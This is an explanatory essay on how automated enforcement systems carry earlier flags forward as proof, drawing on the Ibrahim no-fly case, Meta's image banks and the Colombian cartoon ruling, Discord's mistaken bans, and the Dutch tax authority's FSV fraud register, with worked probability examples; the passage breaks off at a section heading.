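# When automated enforcement treats past flags as proven fact

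## How one decision becomes the next system's evidence

Automated enforcement uses software to find breaches of a rule, such as fraudulent benefit claims, payments with stolen cards, banned images or abusive accounts, and often to act on them. Most of these systems also use records from earlier systems and officials, such as a fraud marker on a customer or a strike against an account. Most of these records are useful, but some are wrong. When a later system treats a wrong record as fact, it carries the error into a new decision, which creates another record.

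An FBI agent mistakenly put Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford University, on the no-fly list by ticking the boxes on a terrorism watchlist nomination form the opposite way from its instructions. Police arrested her at San Francisco airport on January 2, 2005. Officials took her off the list almost at once, but the State Department revoked her visa on January 31. In *Ibrahim v. Department of Homeland Security* (2014), the US District Court for the Northern District of California quoted an internal e-mail about a stack of pending revocations that included hers. According to the e-mail, staff had no time to ask each agent why an investigation existed, so they would accept that "the opening of an investigation itself is a prima facie indicator" of ineligibility. The government conceded at trial that she had never been a threat. The court found that she had good reason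 to suspect the wrongly ticked boxes had caused her visa troubles, but it did not find that they had.

The open investigation was a *flag*, a recorded suspicion about a person, account, transaction or piece of content. A *verdict* is a decision, by a person or a machine, that someone did or did not break a rule. An *inherited verdict* is an earlier flag or verdict that a later system takes as input without examining the case again. The e-mail proposed treating many people this way.

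A *label* is the answer attached to an example a model learns from, such as "fraud" or "not fraud", and it can differ from *ground truth*, which is what is actually the case. For *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), researchers showed human annotators posts that the social network Bluesky had already moderated, and the annotators judged several of them safe. Annotators can be wrong too. Meta acknowledges in *Precision*, its account of how it measures its own accuracy, that the people who check samples of its enforcement sometimes make mistakes, so two people may review a sample, with a third to break ties.

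### A detector and 100,000 claims

Suppose a benefits office receives 100,000 claims, of which 1% are fraudulent. That 1% is the *base rate*, the share of all cases that are real violations. A detector catches 80% of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 2% of the honest ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fraudulent | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Honest | 1,980 | 97,020 | 99,000 |
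| Total | 2,780 | 97,220 | 100,000 |

The 1,980 honest claims that were flagged are *false positives*. *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are real violations, here 800 of 2,780, or about 29%. A later system that treats every flag as proof of fraud is wrong about the other 71%.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer in odds form, which will be useful later. Before the flag, the odds of fraud are 1 to 99. The flag is 40 times as likely on a fraudulent claim as on an honest one (80% against 2%), so its likelihood ratio is 40. Multiplying the initial odds by this ratio gives odds of 40 to 99, or a probability of about 29%.

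The detector wrongly flags only one honest claim in fifty, but its precision is low because honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones by 99 to 1. If only 0.1% of claims were fraudulent, the same detector's precision would fall below 4%. Precision depends on the population as well as the detector, so an office that reuses the flags cannot safely assume that the original precision figure still applies.

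Britain's Department for Work and Pensions justified the rollout of a housing-benefit algorithm with a pilot in which two of every three "high risk" cases involved a wrong payment. After three years of use, the share had halved to one in three, according to Big Brother Watch's *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024), a campaign group's account of data it obtained from the department. These figures don't show why the share fell. Wrong payments include honest mistakes, so the share of cases involving fraud can only have been the same or lower.

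An error rate also depends on its denominator. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) put wrongful removals in one quarter of 2025 at less than 0.1% of everything people posted on Facebook and Instagram. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives a precision of around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026, so roughly one enforcement action in eleven or twelve was a mistake. Both figures can be true because most posts break no rule. Meta put the prevalence of adult nudity on Facebook, for example, at 0.07–0.08%. Precision is the relevant figure for anyone who inherits the verdicts, because they receive only the posts that were acted on. Even if precision stays the same, more enforcement produces more false positives, as Meta's *False Positive Volume* points out.

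### Matching, scoring and training

The simplest way for a system to reuse a past decision is to store it and apply it to new cases that resemble the old one. Lists of banned images work this way, and so does CaseLaw, a moderation system that Lu, Li and colleagues built at the Chinese social platform Xiaohongshu and describe in *Case as Judge* (2026). One model condenses a new post into a structured description, and another turns the description into a list of numbers, so that similar posts get similar numbers. The system then retrieves the 16 closest cases from a library of 40,000. Each case similar enough to pass its own threshold counts as one vote for its label, and the post gets the label with the most votes. If no case passes, the post goes to a human.

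Under these rules, a single stored case can decide what happens to a new post if no other case is close enough to count. If that case's label is wrong, the system can repeat the mistake on every post close to it. Changing the label in the library changes later decisions without any retraining, but someone first has to learn that the label is wrong. The change also does not affect posts already taken down or copies held elsewhere.

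In the Ibrahim case, the court worried mainly about copies of the error. The central watchlist supplied records to eight others, including one used by Canada and one used by Australia, and correcting it would not automatically have corrected the records already exported. People on the lists received no notice. The agent who made the mistake first heard of it eight years later, when lawyers questioned him under oath. The US District Court for the Northern District of California ordered the agencies to search each of their databases, remove or correct every reference to the faulty form, and swear that they had done so.

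A verdict can also become one risk factor in a later score. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, call this a feature feedback loop. A decision changes the recorded facts about a person, and the next decision uses those facts, even though the person may not have changed. Their standard example is a credit score, which changes after one lender's decision and informs the next.

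One of the 100,000 claims might also contain a weak sign of fraud, a detail three times as common in fraudulent claims as in honest ones. Without a flag, the odds of fraud are 3 to 99, or about 3%. With the flag they are 120 to 99, or about 55%. (This assumes that the detector had not already used that detail.) An office that acts on any score above 50% would be acting because of the flag, but the official may see only the 55%. If someone later withdraws the flag, the score ought to drop back to 3%, but it will do so only if the system has recorded which scores included the flag and recomputes them. Meanwhile, whatever the office did at 55% has become a separate record. After revoking Ibrahim's visa, the State Department entered a warning in its visa database that she might be inadmissible, and that entry could outlast the one that had prompted it.

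Training is the third route, and the hardest to undo. The old verdict becomes a label, and training adjusts a model until its answers agree with the labels. TikTok now produces such labels by machine. *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes large models that label videos offline to build training data for the smaller models that police the platform. As safeguards, the company accepts only high-confidence labels automatically, samples them for quality checks, and feeds labels corrected on appeal back into training. The policing models in the paper's own comparison had learned from human labels. But a machine labeller's errors can still be systematic. On sexually suggestive content, the most elaborate of TikTok's labellers wrongly flagged 13.2% of innocent videos in the language group where it did worst, against 8.6% overall.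 A model trained on such labels can learn to make the same uneven errors.

In the benefits example, suppose the office trains a new model on the detector's output, with "flagged" as "fraud" and everything else as "not fraud". The training set now has 1,980 honest claims labeled "fraud" and 200 frauds labeled "not fraud". A model that learns these labels perfectly will reproduce the detector's mistakes. Worse, the office will probably test the model on the same kind of labels, so a perfect copy of the old detector would score 100%. A model that found all 1,000 real frauds and nothing else would score lower, with an apparent precision of 80%, and would seem to miss 71% of the fraud.

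Wrong labels are hard to find afterwards, because a network trained long enough fits them along with the right ones. The usual method is to look for examples the model still fits poorly, and by then few remain. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) tested this on photographs with human labelling errors, after the network had fitted at least 99% of the wrong labels. Standard signals ranked a wrong label as more suspicious than a right one 73–76% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A purpose-built method reached 94–96%, but the owner still has to deal with a list of suspect labels and retrain the model. Training methods that allow for errors in labels (*label noise*) address the problem during training instead.

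If the office investigates only flagged claims, it also never discovers the 200 missed frauds (the problem of *selective labels*). Each new model is then trained on a record that depends partly on what the previous model flagged.

### Counting one flag twice

All three routes carry an error forward. Inheritance can also make the error look better supported than it was. Suppose a second office receives the detector's list and enters each flagged claim in its own files as "suspected fraud". An official who looks up a claimant now sees two records from two offices. If she takes them for independent findings, she multiplies by 40 twice:

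1:99 × 40 × 40 = 1,600:99, or about 94%.

Nobody has examined anything new, so the pile still holds 800 fraudulent claims and 1,980 honest ones. The right likelihood ratio for the second record is 1, because the office copies the flag equally reliably whether the claim is honest or fraudulent. Counting a third record as new evidence too would raise the calculated probability of fraud to 99.8%. Journalists and intelligence analysts call this circular reporting.

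The 94% would have been correct if the second office had tested the claims independently. With the same error rates, it would have confirmed 640 of the 800 fraudulent claims and only about 40 of the 1,980 honest ones. The official cannot tell from the two records whether the second office checked the claim or copied the first record, unless each record also includes its source.

Robots that pool their observations have the same problem. *Distributed Consistent Multi-Robot Semantic Localization and Mapping* (2020) divides out the shared measurement so that it counts only once, which requires knowing which measurement the robots share. When the reports are text, similar wording is a poor guide to whether they share a source. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) studied AI agents reporting on the same underlying evidence and found that combining their reports as if they were independent produced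 severe overconfidence. A filter for duplicate reports was highly sensitive to how the reports represented the evidence but barely sensitive to whether they came from the same source.

Most real cases lie between a pure copy and a fresh test. For example, a second reviewer may read the same file but think it through properly. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) cites the standard result that *k* reports are worth *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones when their errors follow a normal distribution and share a correlation *ρ*. The paper also presents a yes-or-no version in which each source issues three reports, each right 65% of the time. In that version, three agreeing reports from one source are worth 3 independent reports if their errors are unrelated, 1.7 at a correlation of 0.3, about 1.3 at 0.6, and exactly 1 if they are copies.

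An instruction to count every source once is therefore too blunt. Shao and colleagues gave it to four current language models. When the three reports erred independently, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed it almost perfectly, and their estimates moved further from the correct answer because they had discarded good evidence. The same instruction made Claude Haiku 5.5's estimates worse when the errors were independent and better when the reports were copies. The researchers stated the degree of dependence in the prompt, but an enforcement office usually has to guess it.

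In TikTok's labelling system, a second person casts the deciding vote when a person and a model disagree about a video. Chen and colleagues decided against using a second or third model instead, because an extra model often gives the same label as the first and so adds little to a majority vote.

### The case for reusing verdicts

It still makes sense to reuse some past decisions, because much of the material that enforcement systems process has appeared before. In *Analyzing the intention behind harm in order to prevent it*, Meta reviewed two months of the child-exploitation material it had reported to the US clearing house for such reports. More than 90% was identical or visually similar to material it had reported earlier, and copies of six videos made up more than half. Having people judge every copy of those videos afresh would be slow, and it would be cruel to the reviewers.

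Labelling by hand takes a lot of time, even for milder content. A human annotator at TikTok needs 35 to 80 seconds per video, and the company labels about 200,000 videos a day, so labelling each one by hand once would take roughly 2,000 to 4,500 hours of work daily.

A record of past violations is also evidence about a person, though weaker than one might expect. *A longitudinal study of the top 1% toxic Twitter profiles* (Qayyum, 2023) covers 143,000 profiles and reports that a very small number of them produce most of the toxicity, as scored by an automated classifier. But heavy offenders are not typical of people with a record. Bickert (2023), writing as Meta's head of content policy in *How We’re Improving Facebook’s Penalty System*, reported that nearly 80% of users with few strikes did not break the rules again within 60 days. *Trajectories of Blocked Community Members* (2019) found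 that 18% of established members in one online community reoffended within six months of a first block. Participants in *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) likewise thought that most violators are not repeat offenders, although one wanted platforms to be stricter with those who are.

Suppose one in five users with a strike offends again, compared with one in a hundred users without a strike (the second number is invented, since Meta gives none). A strike would then be strong evidence, because users who had one would be twenty times as likely to offend, but a prediction that any one of them would reoffend would still be wrong four times out of five. The reoffending figures also count verdicts, so they include any mistakes in those verdicts. Partly because of such mistakes, which Bickert acknowledged, Meta changed its penalties so that account restrictions usually start at the seventh violation,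 except for serious offences.

The detector's flags deserve the same treatment. Only 29% of them are correct, but they are excellent for choosing which claims to inspect, because inspectors can reach 80% of the fraud by opening fewer than 3% of the files. If the office instead stops payment on all 2,780 flagged claims, it cuts off 1,980 honest ones. The mistake is passing on a flag without its 29% accuracy rate. Preserving that uncertainty means storing the flag with its *provenance*, which records who or what made it, when, on what evidence, and whether anyone has looked at the claim since.

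## Banks of known bad images: Meta's cartoon case and Discord's bans

An image bank is a list of pictures that people have already judged. A platform keeps one so that its software can recognise copies. When the software acts without human review, the original judgment decides what happens to the copy.

When a reviewer decides that a picture breaks a rule, software computes a *hash*, a string of characters, from the image and stores it in the bank. The software then computes a hash for each new upload in the same way and looks for a match. Its response to a match depends on how the platform has set up that bank. At Meta, the software may delete the post, cover it with a warning, or leave it alone because the bank lists harmless pictures, according to the Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), a ruling by the independent panel that reviews Meta's moderation decisions. Meta keeps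 separate banks for separate rules. It can also check existing posts against a bank, so a new entry can take down a picture that has been online for years.

A match shows only that two pictures are alike, as the Center for Democracy & Technology (2022), a US digital rights group, pointed out in a comment on the same case. A photograph of people killed in a terrorist attack may be propaganda in one post and journalism in another, but its hash is the same in both. A post can therefore be wrongly removed even when the image belongs in the bank and the match is correct.

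### Exact and similar matches

Some hashing methods match only identical files. MD5, which companies still use, produces a completely different hash if a single pixel changes, so anyone who crops a banned picture or saves it at lower quality gets past the check.

Perceptual hashing avoids this problem by giving similar pictures similar hashes. The most widely used tool for detecting child abuse images is PhotoDNA, which Microsoft created with Dartmouth College in 2009. Microsoft describes the method in *An Update on Voluntary Detection of CSAM* (child sexual abuse material), an overview from the Tech Coalition, an industry group. The software converts a picture to greyscale, divides it into small blocks, gives each block a number and joins the numbers into a hash. It then measures the distance between that hash and each stored one. The company using the tool decides how small the distance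 must be to count as a match.

A much cruder method shows what that decision involves. It divides a picture into 16 squares and records 1 for each square lighter than the picture's average and 0 for each darker one, which gives 65,536 possible strings. If the company tolerates a difference in up to two squares, each stored string matches 137 of them, or about 0.2%. If it tolerates up to four, each matches 2,517, or nearly 4%. The looser setting catches more altered copies of the banned picture, but also more unrelated pictures.

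Real hashes are much longer, so accidental matches are much rarer. But the hashes of real pictures also cluster. Photographs of two different chessboards may have nearly the same hash, and if one is close to a stored hash, the other probably is too.

Tests of PhotoDNA suggest a false-positive rate of at most 1 in 50 billion, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025). That rate covers only the matching. If a picture should never have been in the bank, the software can correctly recognise a copy and the removal will still be wrong, as happened in Colombia.

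### The police cartoon

In September 2020, during widespread protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon as a comment on someone else's post. The cartoon imitated the crest of the national police and showed three officers with raised batons kicking a person who lay bleeding on the ground next to a book and a pencil. Its text included the words "Bolillo y Pata", which Meta translated as "Baton and Kick".

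Meta removed the comment in January 2022, 16 months after it was posted. By then it had three views and no user reports. The cartoon had matched an entry in a bank for criminal organisations, which fall under Meta's policy on dangerous individuals and organisations. Meta told the Oversight Board that a human reviewer had added the cartoon to the bank by mistake.

To guard against this kind of mistake, Meta requires two reviewers to agree before a picture is added to a bank under this policy. If the procedure worked as Meta described it, both reviewers misjudged the cartoon. If each reviewer misjudged one harmless picture in 20, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would misjudge only one in 400. But they see the same image and apply the same rules, so their mistakes are probably related and the protection is weaker.

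The user appealed, and Meta upheld the removal but changed the reason, deciding that the cartoon broke its rule on violence and incitement rather than the one on dangerous organisations. The appeal had therefore rejected the reason the cartoon was in the bank, but anyone counting appeals would have recorded it as unsuccessful, and so as evidence that the entry was right. Meta later accepted that both decisions were wrong.

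Other users filed 215 appeals against removals of the cartoon, and 210 succeeded (almost 98%). But each successful appeal applied only to one post, and the entry stayed in the bank and kept matching other copies.

The removals and successful appeals set off an automatic alert to Meta's engineers around the time this user's comment came down. A month later, when the Board brought the case to Meta, nobody had reviewed the bank entry or removed it. The Board could not tell whether the engineers had passed the alert on to the people responsible for re-reviewing the picture. After the Board raised the case, Meta restored the comment and the other copies, and reversed the strikes and restrictions that came with the removals.

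The total number of copies is not public. Meta gave the Board a figure after a lengthy check of the data, then barred it from disclosing the figure because, Meta said, it did not accurately reflect the quality of its matching systems. The Board said only that the total was significant, even for a company of Meta's size. The 215 appeals cover only the removals that users contested.

### What Meta changed afterwards

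The Board's ruling on the comment was binding, but its recommendations were not. The Board asked Meta to re-examine entries that often lead to successful appeals, to limit how long a wrong entry can stay in a bank once someone has identified it for review, and to publish error rates for the banks under each policy.

Meta responded in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, a page it last updated in June 2023, and accepted the first recommendation in part. When alerts pick up a cluster of content with many appeals, staff review it, remove wrong entries from the bank, and move harmless pictures to an "ignore" bank to prevent future false positives. If staff only deleted the entry, the next reviewer could make the same mistake with the same picture. But an ignore bank also stores verdicts, and a wrong entry there would protect a picture that should come down.

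Meta also described an "appeals circuit breaker", which pauses a cluster of content so that reviewers can look at it again. This happens after a small number of successful appeals, if the ratio of successful to unsuccessful appeals is high enough. Meta expected more of its teams to adopt the circuit breaker. The company was also in the early stages of testing a "hygiene sweep", which uses appeals to look for patterns in the causes of false positives.

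Meta declined to set a single deadline for every bank because different teams run them for different purposes. At some established banks, staff pull out heavily appealed items within 48 hours for possible re-review. That would have helped with the cartoon, but it only partly meets the Board's request for a limit on the time until a wrong entry is removed. In the cartoon case, the delay came after a prompt alert.

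Meta refused to publish error rates for the banks. It argued that separate figures could mislead, because matching is one part of a larger system and a later step may correct an earlier error. The argument has some merit, since a bank that sends posts to a reviewer does less damage than one that deletes them, even if both contain the same share of wrong entries. But Meta could publish each bank's error rate together with the action that a match triggers. And in the cartoon case, the later steps corrected individual posts but left the source of the error in place. Meta now publishes precision figures for Facebook and Instagram as a whole, but these wouldn't reveal one bad bank, because it would hardly change the average.

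For child abuse images, Meta has since described a check that does not depend on appeals. People audit daily samples of the matches, and an alert system flags high-volume clusters for review, according to Meta's *Processing under EU Regulation 2021/1232* (2025), which covers private messages involving users in the EU during 2024.

The Center for Democracy & Technology had proposed going further and letting users appeal against the bank entry itself, not just the removal of one copy of the picture. Platforms would first have to tell users that the picture was removed because it matched an entry. The proposal would also have let moderators challenge entries they thought were wrong.

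### How many successful appeals are enough?

Meta has not said how many successful appeals it means by "a small number", but a calculation with invented figures gives an idea of a reasonable number.

Suppose 2% of a bank's entries are wrong, and that appeals succeed 95% of the time if the entry is wrong and 5% of the time if it is right. Before any appeal, the odds that a given entry is wrong are 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. A successful appeal is 19 times as likely if the entry is wrong, so each one multiplies those odds by 19.

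| Successful appeals in a row | Odds that the entry is wrong | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1:49 | 2% |
| 1 | 19:49 | 28% |
| 2 | 361:49 | 88% |
| 3 | 6,859:49 | 99% |

One successful appeal is a reason to review the image's entry in the bank when someone has time. Two are enough to pause the entry, and after three there is little excuse for leaving it active.

With these figures, a failed appeal divides the odds by 19, which exactly cancels one successful appeal. The odds therefore depend on how many more appeals succeeded than failed, and for the cartoon that difference reached 205.

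A breaker that counted only successful appeals would work badly for pictures that many people post. If a correct entry attracts 50 appeals, the chance that at least two succeed by mistake is 72%. Requiring two more successes than failures is much safer, because only one correct entry in 361 would ever reach that lead, however many appeals came in. In a bank of 10,000 entries, this breaker would wrongly pause at most about 27 of the 9,800 correct ones, and it would eventually catch all 200 wrong ones as long as people kept appealing. This is presumably why Meta's breaker uses a ratio as well as a count.

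All of this assumes that appeals against the same entry are independent, meaning that once we know whether the entry is right or wrong, the result of one appeal doesn't help us predict the next. Real appeals are unlikely to be independent, because one reviewer may handle several of them or see how a colleague decided the last one. A copied decision adds no evidence, so the probability would stay at 28%. A platform can get closer to independence by sending the appeals to different reviewers and hiding the earlier results from them.

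An appeal may also succeed because of the post more than the picture. If a newspaper wins an appeal over an atrocity photograph, the photograph's entry in the bank may still be right for other posts. So it makes sense for the breaker to pause an entry for review rather than delete it.

The breaker also works only if people appeal. A wrong entry takes an average of 2.2 appeals to build a lead of two. If users contest one removal in twenty, the platform will have removed about 44 harmless posts by then, even if it decides every appeal immediately. The cartoon case shows that a platform can receive plenty of appeals and an alert without anyone acting on them.

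### Discord's bans

In early July 2026, users of Discord, a chat platform popular with gamers, complained that they had lost their accounts after posting pictures of grids, such as chessboards and inventory screens from the game *Minecraft*. *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that one user posted a *Minecraft* screenshot and said Discord permanently suspended their account for it, citing child sexual abuse material.

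GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts* (2026) quotes the company's explanation. Discord's software compares uploads with known harmful material. Because similarity matching produces false positives, a member of staff is supposed to review each flag before the company acts against the account. The software should only pause the user's uploads in the meantime. A bug made it ban the account instead. When staff cleared the accounts, the same bug stopped the software from lifting the bans.

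About 8,200 accounts lost access this way between May and the end of June or early July, and another 200 followed in a single weekend. Grids explain only the last 200 bans, and Discord's chief technology officer attributed the earlier ones to "other benign images". Discord says it has restored everyone, although Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* (2026) mentions a community note on the company's post that disputes this.

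Two things went wrong here, and they need different repairs. First, the system matched harmless pictures to known harmful ones. Discord's statement doesn't establish why. The similarity threshold may have been too loose, or someone may have added a harmless picture to the list. The forum post *Discord bans (then unbans) around 8400 accounts* (donn, 2026) blames a "neural hash collision", but that phrase is the poster's own.

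Discord's *How We Leverage Machine Learning to Fight Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2023) describes using PhotoDNA together with a model that judges how alike two images are from what they depict. Unlike PhotoDNA, the model can find abuse images that are on no list, but that kind of resemblance is weaker evidence than a near-identical copy. In Semafor's *How advances in AI can make content moderation harder — and easier*, Discord's head of safety at the time said that visual similarity gives a baseline for "what could plausibly be unknown CSAM". In 2023 Discord promised that staff would review anything short of an exact PhotoDNA match.

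According to Discord, staff reviewed the flags in 2026 and reached the right conclusion. The second failure was in the workflow. A flag should only have prompted a review, but the bug made it trigger a punishment that stayed in place even after staff had reviewed the image. More accurate matching would have reduced the number of users affected, but it would not have fixed the workflow. If the workflow had been fixed and the matching left unchanged, the same false positives would only have paused each user's uploads.

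Meta's software matched the cartoon correctly, and its reviewers cleared most of the posts that users appealed, but the wrong entry stayed in the bank. Discord's reviewers cleared the accounts, but a bug left the bans in place. Both companies already had the information they needed to correct the mistake. At Discord, a daily comparison of the accounts that staff had cleared with those still banned should have exposed the bug long before July.

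### Why platforms match child abuse images

The argument for matching is strong for known child abuse material, because sharing it is generally illegal whatever the context. So the software's inability to judge context matters much less than it does for a cartoon or a war photograph. The Center for Democracy & Technology, which is wary of matching in general, accepts that it has been relatively effective for this material.

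The copies themselves also do harm. The messaging company Snap, in its contribution to the Tech Coalition's overview, cites a finding from the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for reports of such material. According to NCMEC, 67% of survivors say the circulation of their images affects them differently from the abuse itself, because it never ends. Without matching, someone would have to find and report each new copy.

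The available figures also suggest that errors are far less common than in the cartoon case. Human reviewers at Google rejected 18 of 1,576 hash matches in the EU in 2023 (1.1%) and 10 of 1,834 in 2024 (0.5%), according to the European Commission. These rates are much higher than PhotoDNA's 1 in 50 billion because they are shares of the matches, not of all the innocent images scanned. The rejected matches can also include images that correctly matched an entry that should not have been in the bank.

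Meta took action on about 1.5 million images and videos in 2024. Users appealed 76,900 of these decisions and won about 1,800 times. Meta reports an overturn rate of 0.12% because it divides the successful appeals by all 1.5 million items. An overturn rate usually means the share of appeals that succeed, which was 2.3% overall and 98% for the cartoon.

If the appeal decisions were correct, the true error rate probably lies between those two figures. The lower figure would be correct only if every unappealed decision was right. The higher one would be correct if unappealed decisions were wrong as often as appealed ones, which is unlikely because people who know they shared illegal material have less reason to appeal. The Commission warns against comparing companies on such figures, because Google counted rejections by reviewers and Meta counted reversals, while Microsoft had too little data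 to calculate a rate.

Even 0.12% amounts to 1,800 items that Meta wrongly treated as child abuse material in one year. Companies also report such material to NCMEC, which forwards reports about people in the EU to national authorities. Restoring an account does not by itself withdraw the report.

The Commission still concluded that voluntary detection appears to contribute significantly to protecting children. It cited thousands of identified children and millions of images and videos removed from circulation, but acknowledged that its data were incomplete.

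Leaving a picture out of a bank can also hurt someone. The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* describes two nude images made or altered with AI, one resembling an American public figure and the other an Indian one. Meta had added the first to its bank after seeing media reports. It did not add the second, which the press had not covered, until the Board asked. Private individuals rarely get press coverage, so the Board worried that victims would have to search for every copy themselves.

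The harm from making entries harder to add or easier to pause therefore depends on what the bank contains. Mistakenly pausing the entry for a political cartoon lets a cartoon back onto Facebook, while doing the same for a genuine abuse image lets people share it again. For a bank of abuse images, the platform could keep a doubtful entry active but hold new matches for a human decision, which is roughly what Discord meant to do.

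### Lists that companies share

Companies also use each other's verdicts. Discord says that by late 2023 NCMEC's database held more than 6.3 million hashes of child abuse material, and databases around the world held more than 29 million. Sony's games division checks images against lists from NCMEC and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, and adds new hashes through its own reports to NCMEC. When Discord's staff confirm a new abuse image, its hash goes into the PhotoDNA database, so other platforms can detect the image automatically.

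When companies share a bank of known images, a correct decision at one protects children on all the others' platforms, but a wrong one can lead to removals at companies whose staff have never seen the original picture. Matches on two platforms that use the same bank count as only one piece of evidence.

Some lists reduce the risk by covering a narrow subject. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry body, runs a shared database that covered 320,000 images and videos at the time of the cartoon case. It accepts only content connected with organisations and people on the UN sanctions list or with certain live-streamed attacks. The Center for Democracy & Technology thought the Colombian cartoon would probably not have qualified.

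Google, Microsoft and LinkedIn told the European Commission that their analysts review listed items or check the quality of existing hashes. In the Tech Coalition's overview, Microsoft stresses that the accuracy of matching depends on the quality of the shared lists, but neither the Coalition nor Discord gives error rates for them.

Sharing a list also divides the evidence that an entry is wrong among the companies that use it. Suppose two companies use the same list, and each receives one successful appeal against the same entry. With the figures from the circuit-breaker example, each company would put the chance that the entry is wrong at 28% and leave it active. The two appeals together would raise that chance to 88%. The list's maintainer can combine the appeals only if both companies report them, and any correction then has to reach every copy of the list, as with the terrorism watchlist.

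## The Dutch tax authority's register of fraud signals

From 2013 until February 2020 the Dutch tax authority, the Belastingdienst, kept a central register of possible fraud called the Fraude Signalering Voorziening, or FSV (roughly, "fraud signalling facility"). Officials had to look a person up, read what a colleague had entered and decide what it meant, whereas an image bank can trigger a removal as soon as software finds a match. Offices interpreted entries differently, so the same unchanged record could count as suspicion in one office and proof in another.

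Tahrim Ramdjan, now a journalist, was put in the register in 2013, when he was 15. *Vormgeven aan schadebeleid*, an essay by Kuipers, Huiting and colleagues on the compensation scheme for people in FSV, describes his search for the reason. The first letter he received said only that the register had contained his name. A second cited a tax return from 2013 and a project against systematic fraud. In the autumn of 2022 he went to the tax office, where an official explained that his mother had made a mistake in her return from 2013. She had paid too much tax, and the matter was settled when the office corrected it. Ramdjan still stayed in FSV for seven years with a "fraudster" box ticked beside his name, and nobody could tell him why.

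### What went into the register

Tax officials cannot check every return thoroughly, so they need somewhere to record tips and oddities. In FSV, each of these was called a signal. The departments for individual taxpayers, small and medium-sized businesses, and benefits (allowances for rent, health insurance and childcare) could enter signals. Other parts of the tax authority, including its criminal investigators, could only read them, according to the Belastingdienst's *Uitleg van onderzoek naar gevolgen FSV-registratie*. About 270,000 people had an entry.

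The tax authority hired PwC to find out how being entered in the register had affected people. *Onderzoek effecten FSV Toeslagen* (2021) covers the 9,084 people the benefits department entered between 2014 and 2019, about 3% of everyone in the register. Some of its figures, such as the number of people with a particular box ticked, come from a search of the whole group. Most of the others come from a sample of 450 people, whose cases PwC reconstructed from about ten computer systems before scaling the results up to all 9,084.

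The scaled-up figures are approximate. With a simple random sample of 450, a finding of 12% could mean anything from roughly 800 to 1,400 people. (PwC weighted its sample, so its own margins differ somewhat.)

PwC estimated that 70% of the benefits department's entries began with a suspicion of fraud, such as a tip from a former partner, and that 20% were requests for information. It could find no reason for the remaining 10%. Until 2017 the department also used FSV to manage its workload, so officials entered questions from the public too. PwC's examples include a man who phoned to ask how long a check of his documents would take, because he was running out of money, and a homeowner who discovered that rent benefit in his name had gone to an unknown bank account for years. FSV had a field for recording whether a person was a perpetrator or a victim, but officials did not have to fill it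 in.

The benefits department considered whether a signal deserved investigation before entering it. The two tax departments, which registered far more people, entered signals first and assessed them afterwards. If a signal turned out not to merit investigation, they marked it "closed" and left it where colleagues could still read it.

Some entries also began with discrimination. Kuipers and colleagues describe manuals for selecting income-tax returns in which nationality, sometimes combined with gifts to mosques, counted as a sign of possible fraud. People selected for intensive checks were also added to FSV. On 30 May 2022 the Dutch government acknowledged institutional racism in part of the tax authority. But officials kept poor records of which instructions they had applied and when, so nobody can determine how many entries began this way.

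### How "1x1" came to mean fraud

Each FSV entry had a box marked "1x1", named after a team in the collection department that handled debts outside the automatic process. Benefits staff ticked it to signal possible fraud, but collection staff took the tick as proof of fraud and could refuse the person a personal payment plan or a debt settlement, whatever the investigation had found.

Suppose a family had to repay €24,000 in childcare benefit and could spare €100 a month. (These amounts are invented to illustrate the actual rules.) Under a personal payment plan, the family would pay €2,400 over two years. The tax authority would then stop pursuing the rest, although it could still deduct it from other payments to the family for three years. Without a personal plan, the family would have to pay €1,000 a month for 24 months. If it fell behind and officials blamed it for the debt, the whole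 sum would become due at once.

A debt settlement needs the agreement of every creditor, so the tax authority could block one that the family's landlord and bank had already accepted.

Under the policy in force from 2017, collection staff asked the benefits investigators whether a person was to blame for the debt. When they were busy, they sometimes checked FSV for the 1x1 tick instead. A tick doesn't show how strong the suspicion was or whether anyone followed it up.

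Officials ticked the box for 4,108 people, 45% of the group. The tax authority refused about 1,000 of them a payment plan or settlement. PwC thought it realistic that the tick had led to some of these refusals, but it could not establish the cause of each one, and other reasons may have been decisive.

It is hard to tell from the breakdown whether the tick hurt people whom nobody suspected. About 25% of the people whose entry was an information request had both the tick and a refusal, compared with 7% of those whose entry began as a fraud signal. But most of the information requests came from the collection department itself, which was asking about someone who had applied for a payment plan or settlement. Only people who apply can be refused, so the rate in this group would be high even if nobody had looked at the tick.

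In any case, the tick was poor evidence that an entry had started with a suspicion. Officials ticked the box on 47% of the entries that began as fraud signals and on 36% of the information requests, a likelihood ratio of 1.3. The invented detector at the start had a ratio of 40 for fraud itself. Some of the information requests may have concerned people already under suspicion, so the comparison isn't clean, but an official still learned very little from the tick. Officials ticked the box most often (67%) on the entries whose origin PwC could not trace.

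The tick was also much more common for childcare benefit (57%) than for rent benefit (21%). Childcare benefit usually involves larger sums, so the people most likely to need a payment plan were also the most likely to have the tick.

A separate box marked "fraud", which officials ticked for 3,773 people, was no more reliable. An earlier review by the consulting firm KPMG, *Rapportage verwerking van risicosignalen voor toezicht* (2020), found that benefits staff sometimes ticked it before the investigation had ended. PwC found it ticked even for people whom the investigation had cleared.

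### Cleared people stayed on the lists

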